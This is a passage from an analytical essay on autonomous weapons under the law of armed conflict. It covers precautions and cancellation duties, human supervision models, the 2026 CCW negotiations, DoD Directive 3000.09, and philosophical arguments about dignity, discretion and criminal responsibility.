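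In a crewed aircraft, the pilot can call off the attack. The British manual applies the precautions to anyone who has discretion over how to carry out an attack, even a soldier who opens fire on his own initiative. Nobody on board the six aircraft has that discretion, so the commander and her operators have to notice the problem from a distance. They need sensors that detect it, a link that sends back what the sensors detect, someone with authority to stop the strike without asking a superior, and aircraft that can still turn away.

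Even when all of this works, it may take too long. Suppose a bus comes into view 12 seconds before impact. The video takes 2 seconds to reach an operator, who needs 6 seconds to recognise the bus and press a button. The command takes 1 second to travel back, and the aircraft needs 4 seconds to turn away. That adds up to 13 seconds, so the aircraft hits the bus. Software on board that recognised the bus within a second could turn the aircraft away with 7 seconds to spare.

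An automatic abort is therefore worth having, but it responds only to conditions its designers anticipated. The Harpy breaks off its attack if the radar stops transmitting, but this doesn't protect people who arrive beside a radar that is still on. The ICRC warns that features such as automatic deactivation do not by themselves amount to taking all feasible precautions.

It is also unclear to whom a problem must "become apparent". If the camera records children beside the tank but the software cannot recognise children, the weapon holds the information but nobody is aware of it. The ICRC requires attackers to keep collecting and analysing information up to the launch and, as far as feasible, during the attack, so an army cannot avoid the duty by choosing not to look.

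The ICRC says that using an autonomous weapon does not excuse a failure to take precautions that another available weapon would have allowed. If a commander could not cancel an attack because her aircraft had no radio link, the law may have required her to use aircraft with a link, or a crewed aircraft, if she could have. The same applies if the weapon makes it impossible to give civilians an effective warning. Where nobody can monitor and deactivate a weapon, the ICRC wants it to destroy or disable itself once it no longer serves its purpose.

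### An authorisation that ages

Suppose that at activation, the commander's intelligence puts the chance of civilians being near a target at 2%. Ninety minutes later, a market opens beside the road and the chance rises to 20%. If a strike would kill eight people whenever civilians are near, the expected harm is

at activation: 0.02 × 8 = 0.16 deaths

after the market opens: 0.20 × 8 = 1.6 deaths

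The order, the tank and the weapon are the same, but the expected harm is ten times as high. If her limit is one expected death per strike, a strike that was well under the limit at launch is now over it.

If she could have known about the market, the ICRC would require her to allow for it before launch. Averaging the risk over the mission would not be enough. With 90 minutes at 2% and 30 minutes at 20%, the average chance is 6.5% and the average expected harm is 0.52 deaths, which is within her limit, but the expected harm from every strike in the last half hour would exceed it. She should end the mission after 90 minutes or keep the aircraft away from the market area from then on.

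If she could not have foreseen the market, her order may have been lawful when she gave it, but she has to reconsider it once she learns of the market. Reviews at fixed times are not enough, since a review every 30 minutes could leave the aircraft attacking for almost half an hour after the market opened. She should review the order as soon as she gets news that affects it, such as a report of a market, a ceasefire or a change in her own plans. The aircraft should also alert her when they detect more people than she assumed.

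The aircraft can do some of this reassessment themselves. Suppose their cameras detect people near a target 80% of the time when people are present, and never report people who aren't there. If a camera detects nobody, Bayes' rule lowers the chance that civilians are nearby from 20% to 4.8%. The expected harm falls to 0.38 deaths, which could bring a strike back within the limit even while the market is open. But software that has no data about the market still starts from 2%, so the same camera result lowers its estimate to 0.4%, about a twelfth of the correct figure.

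The aircraft's state update can correct the estimate of harm if the software starts with the right information. It cannot determine whether the tank still matters to the commander's plan, or whether one expected death is still an acceptable limit for destroying it. On Sari's view, the update could fulfil whatever part of the duty the software performs well enough. On the ICRC's view, the update is a technical task, and a person must still judge whether the attack remains lawful. Under either view, the aircraft can hold fire on their own when the estimate exceeds the limit, but letting them decide that an old order is still valid is much riskier.

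The commander must also decide what the aircraft should do when they cannot hear from her. Suppose jamming blocks 30% of messages. If the aircraft keep attacking until she tells them to stop, 30% of her cancellations will not reach them. If they need a new authorisation every ten minutes, 30% of those will not reach them, and they will hold fire when they could lawfully have attacked. The enemy could then protect its tanks by jamming the link. Near a market, requiring regular authorisation fits the duty to cancel much better, because a lost message would leave a tank undamaged rather than lead the aircraft to kill shoppers.

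### One attack or several

The treaty defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary", which leaves open whether one activation followed by six strikes is one attack or six. The ICRC would count six, because it treats each time the weapon selects and strikes a particular person or object as a separate attack, but it considers all six to have begun when the weapon was activated. It supports this timing by comparison with mines, since a 1996 protocol applies several of the rules on attacks from the time someone lays the mine.

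Others disagree about when an attack begins. Diego Mauri, whom Sari cites, thinks it begins when the weapon releases force against a selected target. The duty to cancel may then cover only the last few seconds, rather than the whole two hours it would cover if the attack began at activation. Even so, Sari's reading would protect people in the square before the weapon releases force, because the duty to verify continues until the aircraft have singled out a target.

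Whether an activation counts as one attack or several also affects proportionality. Suppose five strikes each gain 8 points of military advantage and carry 0.1 expected deaths. A sixth, on a broken-down tank beside the market, gains 1 point and carries 2 expected deaths. If the whole activation counts as one attack, it gains 41 points for 2.5 expected deaths, and the sixth strike is easy to overlook. If each strike counts as a separate attack, someone has to justify 2 expected deaths for 1 point of advantage.

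Several states, including France, Germany and the United Kingdom, want to judge the military advantage of an attack "as a whole". The ICRC accepts this for strikes that belong together, such as those meant to destroy the several radars of a single air-defence system. Such an attack must still be a finite event with defined limits, so a commander cannot count the advantage of winning the war. If the strikes are unrelated, she must judge each one's advantage separately, even if she activated all the weapons with one command.

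Some strikes do belong together. Suppose bombers can get through only if four radars are destroyed, and each strike carries one expected civilian death. Destroying one radar alone gains almost nothing, but it helps open the route as part of the larger attack. If each of four weapons has an 80% chance of destroying its radar, the chance of destroying all four is 0.8⁴, or about 41%. The commander therefore has to weigh four expected deaths against about a 41% chance of opening the route.

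If the weapons attack one after another and the first one misses, the route stays closed because there is no spare weapon. The other three strikes would then cause an expected three deaths for almost no military gain. The commander should cancel them, but she can do so only if someone learns of the miss in time and can still reach the other weapons.

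## Human supervision and the limits states are negotiating

If the first weapon in the attack on four radars misses, the commander can call off the other three only if she has kept some control over them. She can require the aircraft to wait for approval before each strike, let them attack while someone who can stop them watches, or set limits before activation and leave them to work within those limits. The first two options differ most when nobody responds, because aircraft that need approval hold fire and supervised aircraft attack.

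### What each control can prevent

| Problem | Approving each strike | Supervising with power to stop | Limits set before activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software takes a tractor for a tank | Stops the strike if the reviewer notices | Stops the strike if the supervisor notices in time | Help only if they exclude the place where the tractor is |
| A bus arrives late | No help after approval, unless someone can still abort | Stops the strike if the link is fast enough | Help only if the software can detect the bus |
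| The enemy jams the link | No strikes | Strikes continue, unless the aircraft need regular authorisation | Strikes continue within the limits |
| The software changes its own target profile | Reviewer may catch single mistakes | Supervisor may catch single mistakes | A ban on model updates prevents the change |

Limits restrict how much damage the software can do if it is bad at telling a tractor from a tank, but they do not make it more accurate. A short mission also leaves less time for surprises. If there is a 5% chance each hour that a crowd gathers somewhere unexpected, the chance is about 2.5% over 30 minutes and almost 10% over two hours.

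A cap on the number of strikes can matter even when a commander has already limited the area and the time. Six aircraft carrying one weapon each don't need a cap, because they can make only six strikes. But if an army sent 600 of them into the same square for the same two hours, the limits on area and time would allow a hundred times as many mistakes.

The commander could also combine the three controls by requiring approval for any strike within 500 metres of the road, having an operator watch the rest of the square, and keeping the area and time limits in force everywhere.

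### Two minutes or twenty seconds

Suppose a larger force proposes 60 strikes an hour and each gets two minutes of review. That is 120 minutes of work every hour, enough to occupy two people without pause. In practice two are not enough, because proposals come in bunches and a backlog that forms when both are busy never clears. With three reviewers, a standard queueing formula with random arrivals and variable review times gives an average wait of about 53 seconds before review begins. A tank driving at 40 km/h would move almost two kilometres during that wait and the two-minute review.

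At 20 seconds each, one person can review the same 60 proposals in 20 minutes of the hour, which will appeal to an army short of staff. In 20 seconds, the reviewer can look at a picture, compare it with the target profile and check that the location is inside the square, but can't send another aircraft round to look from the other side, ask a neighbouring unit whether its vehicles have strayed, or find out when anyone last checked the farm for civilians. Israeli officers reportedly spent about 20 seconds on each of Lavender's targets.

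More time helps only if the reviewer can use it to look at something other than the image that misled the software.

On the civilian road, where 19% of the software's flags are right, 60 proposed strikes would include about 11 on military vehicles and 49 on civilian ones. If a reviewer with independent evidence approves every strike on a military vehicle and rejects 90% of those on civilian vehicles, the reviewer approves about 16 strikes, and 70% of them are on military vehicles. If the reviewer rejects only half of the strikes on civilian vehicles, about 36 are approved, and fewer than a third of them are on military vehicles.

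Deference to the software has a similar effect. Suppose the first reviewer can spot 90% of the civilian vehicles when she thinks for herself, but accepts the software's answer without thinking in 60% of cases. She now catches only 36% of them, and about a quarter of the strikes she approves are right. Distrusting the software doesn't by itself make the approved strikes more accurate. An officer who rejects half of the proposals at random halves the number of civilian vehicles hit, but the strikes he approves are no more accurate than the software's flags.

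An army could measure how often its reviewers catch mistaken targets by mixing known civilian vehicles into the system's strike proposals during exercises. Adding three an hour for 40 hours would produce 120 test cases, enough to estimate a reviewer's catch rate to within about nine percentage points. Without such an estimate, a rule that a human must approve each strike means little, because a reviewer who catches no mistakes still complies with it.

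### Stopping a strike in progress

Supervision needs fewer people as long as most attacks are sound, but it fails when several happen at once. Suppose all six aircraft attack together and each sends the operator a picture of its target 30 seconds before impact. The radio link and the turn away take 7 seconds, as in the earlier example of the bus, which leaves her 23 seconds. She needs 6 seconds to judge each picture, so she can check three targets, and the other three strikes go ahead unexamined. If the aircraft attacked six seconds apart, she could check all six. A single command to stop every attack would also help, though it would stop the good strikes along with the bad one.

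Some weapons are too fast even for that. In the UN talks on autonomous weapons, one proposal would have had people retain the capacity to act on their judgement throughout a weapon's operation. Singapore's delegate replied that air defences may face threats only seconds away, too soon for a person to intervene meaningfully, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript and not an official record. That is a good objection to requiring a stop button on every weapon. It is much weaker for the six aircraft, which would lose little by circling for another minute.

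### What the Pentagon requires

Directive 3000.09 does not choose among the three controls, because the "appropriate levels of human judgment" it calls for depend on the weapon and the situation. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, the phrase means human involvement in the broader decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, not manual control of it. The primer also notes that American policy does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons.

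The directive is more specific about testing, where the Department of Defense wants realistic trials against an enemy who adapts and uses countermeasures. A weapon must complete its attacks within a time and area consistent with the commander's intentions. If it can't, it must break off or request the operator's input. Operators must have displays they can understand and clear procedures for switching functions on and off. Garamone (2023) reports in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* that those who authorise or operate the weapons must also act with appropriate care and follow the law of war and the rules of engagement.

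Senior officials review most new autonomous weapons twice, before formal development and again before fielding. Supervised systems that defend bases or crewed ships against sudden attacks by missiles and other objects are exempt, so a gun like Phalanx would not need this review, but the six aircraft would. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review if the military need is urgent.

The directive sets no minimum time for reviewing a target, no maximum area or duration, and no cap on the number of strikes. It does not forbid weapons that target people or weapons that keep learning after deployment. A commander could therefore activate the aircraft for two hours, lose contact with them, and still comply, provided the aircraft have passed their tests and reviews and she has used them with due care.

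The text may be out of date. The update that the president ordered in June was due on 3 September. Tan described it as still pending in late July, and no reliable public evidence since then shows that the Pentagon has issued it. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that the president's memorandum also requires an annual review. CSIS wants the new version to treat software that combines sensor feeds and selects targets as part of the weapon system. That would bring decision-support systems such as Maven closer to the rules for weapons, even when an officer gives the final order.

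According to NDTV, the Pentagon's targeting manual suggests that the speed of future warfare may require "completely autonomous systems", and it calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines on AI without supplying them.

### The elements of September 2026

States are discussing limits on autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. Its protocols already restrict mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. The parties decide by consensus, so a single state can block a new rule. A group of government experts spent 30 days in formal meetings between 2024 and 2026 drafting non-binding "elements of an instrument", which it adopted by consensus on 4 September 2026. According to the chair's summary in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* (an automatic transcript), the elements define the weapons,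 confirm that the law of armed conflict applies, require "control and human judgment", and list ways to reduce risk and keep people responsible.

Hours before the adoption, the chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, read out the group's understanding of its definition. According to the United Nations transcript, a weapon counts if it is capable of identifying, selecting and attacking targets by itself, whatever its designers built it for. The definition, like American policy, treats weapons sent against a particular formation differently, but it covers the six aircraft. A Patriot battery seems to fall within it too, even in manual mode, because it is still capable of firing by itself. Blanchard and Bruun would instead classify it by how its crew has set it up.

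After a long argument, "control and human judgment" replaced "human judgment and control", the wording in earlier drafts. In 2025 the United States objected that the earlier wording was a new term and not a legal requirement. According to *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, by Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that follows the talks, American delegates also warned that states would read a single combined standard in different ways. Israel preferred the new order because the old one suggested continuous control over a weapon in operation. It argued that people can also exercise judgment through design, planning and the decision to activate.

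The Red Cross took a surprisingly similar position on that point. Its delegate told the same session that the law does not necessarily require direct control over the weapon itself, but that people must control the weapon's effects in the circumstances of each attack. The United Nations transcript shows that the main disagreement was over the measures for achieving this, such as limits on targets, area and duration. The Red Cross considered all of them compulsory, and already modest because the draft set no maximum area or duration. Canada thought they should vary with the context and were not cumulative obligations. Bangladesh warned that phrases such as "can limit" would turn essential safeguards into options.

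Some limits became weaker during the talks. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the group's December draft, included limits on the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements. It also barred a system from significantly changing its own mission parameters, including by machine learning in real time. By the last session the text no longer limited the number of engagements, and the Red Cross, Portugal, Ireland and Egypt asked for that limit to be restored. The example of the 600 aircraft suggests that they were right.

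On 3 September In den Bosch also removed a paragraph that, according to Austria, dealt with manufacturing among other things. In another United Nations transcript, he explains that some states would not accept "shall", which belongs in a treaty, and that "should" might have weakened existing duties.

The limit on changing mission parameters was apparently still in the draft the next day. Türkiye stated for the record that the paragraph did not rule out autonomous functions, such as navigation and self-protection, within parameters that a person had already authorised. A week later, France listed this limit and legal reviews of modified systems among the things missing from the adopted elements. The United States also said the group had run out of time on the question of reviewing modifications. Austria complained that a few delegations, which it did not name, had brought in far-reaching changes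 at the last minute. The limit on changing parameters and the review of modified systems are the two most important omissions for a weapon that learns.

### Two more years

The experts passed their elements to the convention's Review Conference, which ran in Geneva from 16 November to early on 21 November. Before it opened, Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a binding treaty. Khaama Press, an Afghan news agency relaying Reuters, reported that around 100 countries supported adopting binding rules fairly soon and that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the approach.

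The conference instead gave the experts a new mandate for 2027 and 2028 to develop an instrument and then recommend whether it should be legally binding. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that some delegations would not accept the word "negotiate", so the conference settled on "develop". Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, told reporters that the path to a binding treaty was "still open", according to the Turkish broadcaster A News. But the states that opposed a binding treaty in November can still block one in 2028.

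In October the UN General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, approved a resolution calling for the negotiation of an instrument. A News, quoting the Red Cross, reports that 163 states support the call. The General Assembly had been more cautious the year before, when it asked the convention's parties to complete the elements "with a view to future negotiations". Such resolutions show the level of support but do not oblige the parties to act. They also matter because the Assembly can act by majority vote, and campaigners have named it as a possible place to start negotiations if talks under the convention stay blocked.

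Russia told the September meeting that it saw no convincing argument for new restrictions. It maintained that existing law applies in full, that these weapons could reduce the harm of war, and that each state should decide how to exercise human control. The United States also argues that existing law suffices, according to a March Reuters report published by ThePrint. In September it asked for several years of more detailed work on how that law applies, with technical subgroups and voluntary exchanges about what states do in practice.

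The American request has some merit, because a treaty that repeated the word "feasible" would change nothing for commanders. But Sari and the ICRC disagree over what Article 57 lets a machine do, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that existing law suffices. Only states can settle that dispute, though more study may clarify it.

The states that want a treaty argue mostly that time is short and that rules should be uniform across countries. Austria fears a "myriad of national approaches" and thinks another round of discussion won't resolve what the last one left open. Brazil's ambassador complained after the November conference that technology was moving faster than diplomacy. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), issued with Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots, asked for a one-year mandate and accused some states of using the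 consensus rule to prevent progress.

Moving the talks outside the convention would avoid the veto, but it might produce a treaty that binds mainly states without such weapons. South Africa wants a negotiating mandate but warned against moving the talks, as did India and South Korea. A treaty without the major military powers would not restrain the Russian drones over Zaporizhzhia, but it could still affect what its members buy and which joint operations they take part in.

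The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects people cannot predict, and to restrict all others. In a working paper for the last expert session, the ICRC (2026) also kept its demand that these other weapons attack only objects that are military by nature. The six aircraft would not fall under the ban on targeting people, because they were sent against armoured vehicles, even though a tank has a crew. The civilian road would still count against them.

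### Weapons that change after activation

The table applies each set of rules to the two kinds of update. Some entries are inferences, because few of the texts distinguish between the two.

| Rules | State update | Model update by people between missions | In-service learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | Allowed within tested limits | Allowed after suitable testing, with new senior approval for some substantial changes | No explicit ban, but hard to test beforehand |
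| Draft of December 2025 | Allowed | Allowed | Barred if it significantly changes mission parameters |
| Elements of September 2026 | Allowed if people can understand the effects | Allowed, with the rules on reviewing it left open | No agreed specific limit |
| Red Cross proposals | Allowed within strict limits on targets, area and time | Allowed after a new legal review if it changes how the weapon selects or attacks | Probably banned if it makes the effects unpredictable |
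| Russian position | Existing law only | Existing law only | Existing law only |

The missing limit from December would not have covered every model update. If "mission parameters" means the area, the duration and the type of target, a recogniser could retrain itself in flight without changing any of them. The aircraft would still search the same square for armoured vehicles until the end of the second hour, but the retrained recogniser might now classify a tractor as one. To prevent this, a rule would have to cover both the target profile and the software that applies it.

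The word "significantly" also raised concerns at a consultation in January, as did AI that updates continuously (Acheson, 2026, *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns*). In September the chair preferred "material" because terms such as "substantially" were ambiguous, but "material" is no easier to apply to a long series of small updates.

The adopted elements may still limit in-service learning indirectly, because they require that people be able to understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects in different circumstances. A commander cannot study in advance how the recogniser will behave after an hour of learning, so a state that took the requirement seriously would have to restrict such learning tightly. Another state could avoid that conclusion by taking Türkiye's position. Türkiye joined the consensus on the understanding that references to control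 and human judgment create no new legal standard.

State updates are easier to defend, but they can also surprise people. Six aircraft with fixed software may all turn towards the road because one of them reports a target there, even though nobody planned for six attacks in the same place. A cap on strikes near the road would prevent this, but a ban on model updates would not. The cap would work equally well if the attacks happened because a recogniser had learned to mistake buses for troop carriers.

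## Whether the decision to kill may be delegated, and who answers for it

A cap on strikes limits how many people the six aircraft can kill by mistake, but some critics think software should not choose anyone to kill. They argue that it violates the dignity of the person killed, that commanders have a duty to keep an open mind, or that it is difficult to hold anyone responsible afterwards. Defenders mostly answer that such weapons could kill fewer civilians than human soldiers do.

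### Killed as a data point

The argument from dignity can be set out in four steps:

1. Every person has a worth that others must respect, even when they may lawfully kill that person.
2. Respecting it means deciding to kill with an understanding of what a human life is worth.
3. Software has no such understanding and only compares sensor data with a profile.
4. Therefore nobody may leave the choice of whom to kill to software, however accurate it is.

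The philosopher Peter Asaro argues in *On banning autonomous weapon systems* (2012) that states and individuals have a duty not to let a machine start using lethal force unless a human has judged it legitimate "in each and every case". Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) also opposes delegating the decision to kill, objecting that the algorithms "reduce people to data points".

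In *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, Heller (2023) replies that soldiers seldom kill with the respect that the second step requires. A bomber crew at 25,000 feet never sees the people below. In "signature strikes", American drone crews have killed unidentified men whose behaviour fitted a pattern. In a firefight, Heller adds, most soldiers simply want to survive. *Robots and Respect* (2016), a response to the philosopher Robert Sparrow, likewise argues that the supposed moral difference between autonomous and accepted weapons is illusory.

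Some critics add that people dread being killed by a machine more than by a soldier. Heller answers that the evidence for this comes from Yemen and concerns drones with human pilots, and that people being bombed cannot tell whether a human or a machine chose the target.

These replies show that the dignity argument applies to more than autonomous weapons, not that killing without respect is acceptable. A defender of dignity could consistently condemn signature strikes too. The objection to calculation also applies more widely. The software might enter a farmer in the square as 0.6 expected deaths, but staff officers do much the same with casualty tables.

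Heller admits that he cannot refute someone who would reject autonomous weapons even if they killed fewer people. The disagreement is then about how many extra deaths to accept in order to keep the decision to kill with a human. Even Sparrow, a leading critic of these weapons, accepts that fewer civilian deaths would be a strong reason to use them.

Part of the objection remains even for someone who cares only about outcomes. If the software mistakes a tractor for a tank, its estimate of harm leaves out the driver, who is then killed.

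### A decision made too early

Lieblich and Benvenisti (2016), in *The obligation to exercise discretion in warfare*, look for an objection that depends neither on dignity alone nor on predictions about accuracy. They take it from administrative law, the law on how officials use their powers:

1. An army with power over civilians' lives resembles a government agency, and owes them a decision based on the facts of their case.
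2. Officials who must use their judgement may not bind themselves to a fixed rule in advance. In war, this duty lasts until the moment of attack.
3. An autonomous weapon's program fixes in advance how it will respond, and the weapon cannot question the program.
4. Therefore a commander who lets it make the final choice breaks her duty, even if the result is good.

In *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Obligation to Exercise Discretion*, a talk at the UN expert meeting in April 2016, Lieblich finds this obligation in Article 57(1) of Additional Protocol I, which requires "constant care" to spare civilians. He argues that discretion is needed because people deserve to have their own case considered and because nobody can foresee a complicated situation well enough to decide it beforehand.

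The obvious reply is that every weapon fixes a decision in advance, because a gunner cannot recall a shell. Lieblich answers that very little can change while a shell is in the air. Heller gives two examples that are harder to dismiss: the Mark 46 torpedo, in service since the 1960s, which hunts any submarine within range, and the Cold War Captor mine, which waited for Soviet submarines to pass. Lieblich does not discuss either weapon, but he says that comparing autonomous weapons to landmines shows what is wrong with landmines.

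If the objection depends on the time gap, its strength varies with the mission. It is strong against a two-hour mission beside a civilian road but weak against a ten-minute search of open sea. That does not fit well with Lieblich's conclusion that humans must make the final decision whenever human lives are affected.

### Whether live updating keeps the decision open

The six aircraft do not commit to a strike until the last few seconds, but this does not answer Lieblich, because the rules for responding to what they observe were fixed before launch. In the formula a = f(b, m), a state update changes only b, their information about the square. The aircraft wait for a bus to pass because a programmer anticipated buses. If a woman on a tractor waves a white sheet and the software cannot represent a white sheet, her signal has no effect on what the aircraft do.

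In-service learning changes m, the model, as well. It does so by an update rule, u:

new m = u(old m, results)

Somebody also chose the utility function u before launch, deciding which results count as good and how much weight each one gets. A weapon that learns only from confirmed hits will not learn to hold fire when it sees white sheets, however long it fights. Engineers could add a second rule that revises u, but they would have to choose that rule in advance too.

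When a weapon learns, the choice fixed in advance therefore lies in its update rule. Learning partly meets Lieblich's concern about complicated situations, because the weapon can adapt to things nobody predicted, but it does nothing to ensure that anyone considers the woman's case. It also weakens the commander's judgement when she activates the weapon, since she can't know which version of the software will choose the target an hour later.

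Lieblich argues that the same regress does not apply to soldiers, although their brains also change in ways they did not choose, because people can think about their own thinking (metacognition). A soldier can notice that his orders did not foresee the situation in front of him and ask whether they still make sense. Lieblich limits his argument to machines without this ability, so it would no longer apply if software acquired it. He rejects the simpler fix of programming a weapon to freeze in complicated situations, because recognising that a situation is complicated already takes judgement.

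The first step of the argument is the most open to doubt. Lieblich expected armies to use these weapons mainly against armed groups in weak states, where the comparison with a government agency is plausible. Much of the evidence since then comes from Ukraine, where two states are fighting with large armies. It is hard to regard an enemy tank crew there as people under the attacker's administration. This doubt does not weaken his argument about the civilians on the road. Lieblich replies that some judgement is needed even against soldiers, for instance to tell whether a man is too badly wounded to fight.

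In *Programmed to Obey*, Shany and Shereshevsky (2025) object to autonomous weapons even if the weapons follow the law better than people do. The law permits soldiers to kill lawful targets but does not oblige them to, and a human can choose to hold fire. Heller answers that an enemy soldier spared today may murder prisoners tomorrow, and that an army whose soldiers often held back would lose, which is bad if it is defending its country.

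Programmers could build in some restraint, such as a ban on attacking tanks driving away from the front. That would save lives only in situations somebody had thought of, so it would not replace what Shany and Shereshevsky want to preserve.

### Fewer deaths per strike

The case for autonomous weapons rests mainly on their consequences:

1. Other things being equal, armies should use the means of attack that harms the fewest civilians.
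2. Soldiers make deadly mistakes because of fear, anger, fatigue and bias, which do not affect software.
3. Sensors and software will keep improving, and human judgement will improve much less.
4. Therefore autonomous weapons will come to harm fewer civilians than soldiers do, and armies should then use them.

Arkin, the roboticist who designed the ethical governor, is an early source for this view. *Autonomy in the Battlespace* (Wagner, 2012) cites Arkin's 2009 book for the argument that unmanned systems can reduce civilian casualties because they can watch a target for longer and aim more precisely. Heller goes further and thinks Article 57(1) would oblige a state to use autonomous weapons if they reduced civilian deaths.

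Heller predicts that these weapons will follow the law better than soldiers, but his confidence varies. In his abstract, he writes that this is "only a matter of time". In his conclusion, he calls it "highly likely" at one point, but at another claims only that it is hard to exclude the possibility. To show that machines can recognise uniforms, he cites a Chinese company's system that sorted photographs of consumer goods with 94.78% accuracy, about as well as people. Shaya's tests showed how far such scores can drop in new surroundings.

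*Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* makes a more limited defence. In a war between regular armies, telling a tank from other objects mostly means recognising its shape or signature. According to the article, if an anti-tank weapon sometimes hits construction vehicles, using it near a building site may be unlawful, but the weapon itself is not unlawful for that reason. This seems right, and it makes the commander responsible for knowing which objects the weapon misidentifies as tanks and where those objects are.

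To test the main claim, an army would have to assign similar missions at random to people and to autonomous weapons, then send investigators who did not know which had carried out each strike. If people killed civilians in 20% of strikes and the weapons did so in 10%, about 200 strikes by each would probably be enough to detect the difference. If the rates were 2% and 1%, it would take about 2,300 each. Few people would accept such an experiment on a real battlefield, but an army could begin by running the software alongside human crews, without letting it fire, and checking what it would have attacked.

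The comparison must also include human operators who work away from the fighting. Heller compares autonomous weapons with frightened, exhausted soldiers in close combat, but the commander of the six aircraft could instead have an operator approve each strike from a safe room, using the same cameras and software. That operator might do better than either the soldier or the software alone.

The existing evidence falls well short of what this comparison requires. The studies of strikes in Iraq and Raqqa cover attacks that people ordered, so they supply at most the human side. On the autonomous side, the Zaporizhzhia drone is a single disputed case with no matching human attack.

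### More strikes and more wars

A weapon that kills fewer civilians per strike can still kill more in total, because

total deaths = number of strikes × average deaths per strike

Suppose soldiers carry out 1,000 strikes that kill an average of 0.2 civilians each, or 200 in total. Autonomous weapons halve the average to 0.1, but they are cheap and fast, so the army carries out 3,000 strikes and kills 300 civilians. Wagner mentions reports that remotely operated weapons, by reducing the risk to armies' own soldiers, led armies to launch attacks they would not otherwise have launched. If strikes increased tenfold, as CSIS reported for Maven, civilian deaths per strike would have to fall by more than 90% for the total to fall.

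Extra strikes might also shorten a war or replace artillery barrages that would have killed more people. A fair count would therefore compare the deaths incurred in achieving the same military result, not just the deaths per strike.

Autonomous weapons may also lead to more wars. Heller considers this the most persuasive objection to them, since voters in democracies mind losing robots less than losing soldiers. He adds a second reason that critics usually miss. In survey experiments in two Western countries, support for military action fell as the number of foreign civilians killed rose, so a weapon that spared civilians would also remove some of the public's reluctance to go to war.

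Heller still opposes a ban, because it would expose soldiers, including those defending their own country, to avoidable danger in order to deter their leaders. He also points out that the reasoning for a ban would count against high-altitude bombers and sniper rifles. These are good arguments, but they do not show that autonomous weapons would reduce total harm. Heller also fears that humane war fought by machines could become endless.

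### Sparrow's responsibility gap

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, asks whom we should hold responsible when an autonomous weapon does something that would normally be a war crime. His argument is roughly this:

1. A war can be fought justly only if someone can justly be held responsible for the deaths in it.
2. The designers can't be, because they built the weapon to choose for itself.
3. The officer who sent it can't be, because she did not control what it chose.
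4. The machine can't be, because nobody can punish it.
5. Therefore it is unethical to use such weapons in war.

Sparrow acknowledges that an army could simply declare the officer responsible. But he objects that officers would then sometimes answer for "actions over which they had no control" (quoted in Danaher 2017, *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap*).

Heller replies that human soldiers leave the same gap in responsibility. A soldier who destroys an ambulance because he honestly takes it for a tank has not committed a war crime, even if the mistake was grossly careless. Neither has a bombardier if an unexpected wind carries his bombs into a suburb. Heller would judge autonomous weapons by whether they make such errors more often than soldiers do. In *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, Schulzke would assign responsibility through the chain of command, which already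 divides it among people of different ranks.

Sparrow's third step is also too quick. Although the commander does not control which vehicle the aircraft choose, she decides whether to launch them, where, and for how long. She can justly be blamed for taking an unreasonable risk, even if nobody could have predicted the particular deaths. The step is more convincing when the weapon learns after launch and nobody has told her what it might learn, although in that case someone still decided to give her that weapon.

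### The trailer

Suppose the six aircraft can retrain their recognition software in flight, and the enemy has hung tyres on its tanks. Forty minutes after activation, one aircraft destroys one of these tanks, retrains its software on the pictures, and sends the new version to the other five. Half an hour later, another aircraft attacks a farm trailer loaded with tyres and kills four people riding on it. The software version at activation would have scored the trailer 0.35, well below the attack threshold of 0.9, but the new version scores it 0.93.

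The commander's criminal guilt depends on her state of mind. According to Heller, the International Criminal Court's statute requires both intent and knowledge for direct responsibility, while customary law sometimes accepts recklessness, which means knowing the crime could result and going ahead anyway. The commander intended to destroy tanks. If nobody warned her about farm vehicles, she made an honest mistake and is not guilty of a war crime. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* explains that, under the Rendulic rule, courts must judge her on the information reasonably available to her at the time. If she had read that updates like this one make the weapon mistake trailers for tanks, and knew there were farms in the square, a prosecutor could argue recklessness. The case would be stronger if the same error had killed a family the week before.

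A military commander can be guilty of failing to prevent or punish his subordinates' crimes if he knew or should have known about them, but a machine does not count as a subordinate. If none of the people involved had a guilty mind, the commander is not guilty either. If one of them did, prosecutors may not have to identify that person. In the case of Naser Orić, the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that it is enough to show that the culprits belonged to a group under the commander's control. This makes it harder for programmers, officers and officials to escape responsibility by blaming one another.

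Suppose the operator's screen showed a notice that the software had changed, which did not mention trailers, and later a picture of the trailer 20 seconds before impact. She could be guilty if she saw people sitting on the tyres, had time to stop the strike and knowingly let it continue. If the picture was too blurred to show them, she probably is not.

Suppose the developer's tests had shown this confusion and an engineer left it out of the manual. Heller gives a similar example, in which a programmer knows that the software confuses police uniforms with military ones. Heller thinks the programmer could be convicted of aiding and abetting, even though the officer who used the weapon could not. That is doubtful, because aiding normally means helping someone else commit a crime, and the officer committed none. The court's statute also covers a person who commits a crime through someone who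 is innocent, but a prosecutor would still have to prove the engineer's intent and knowledge. Knowing that a weapon sometimes makes mistakes falls well short of knowing that it will kill this family. *Banning Autonomous Weapons* adds that even the people who write learning programs often cannot follow how the programs reach decisions.

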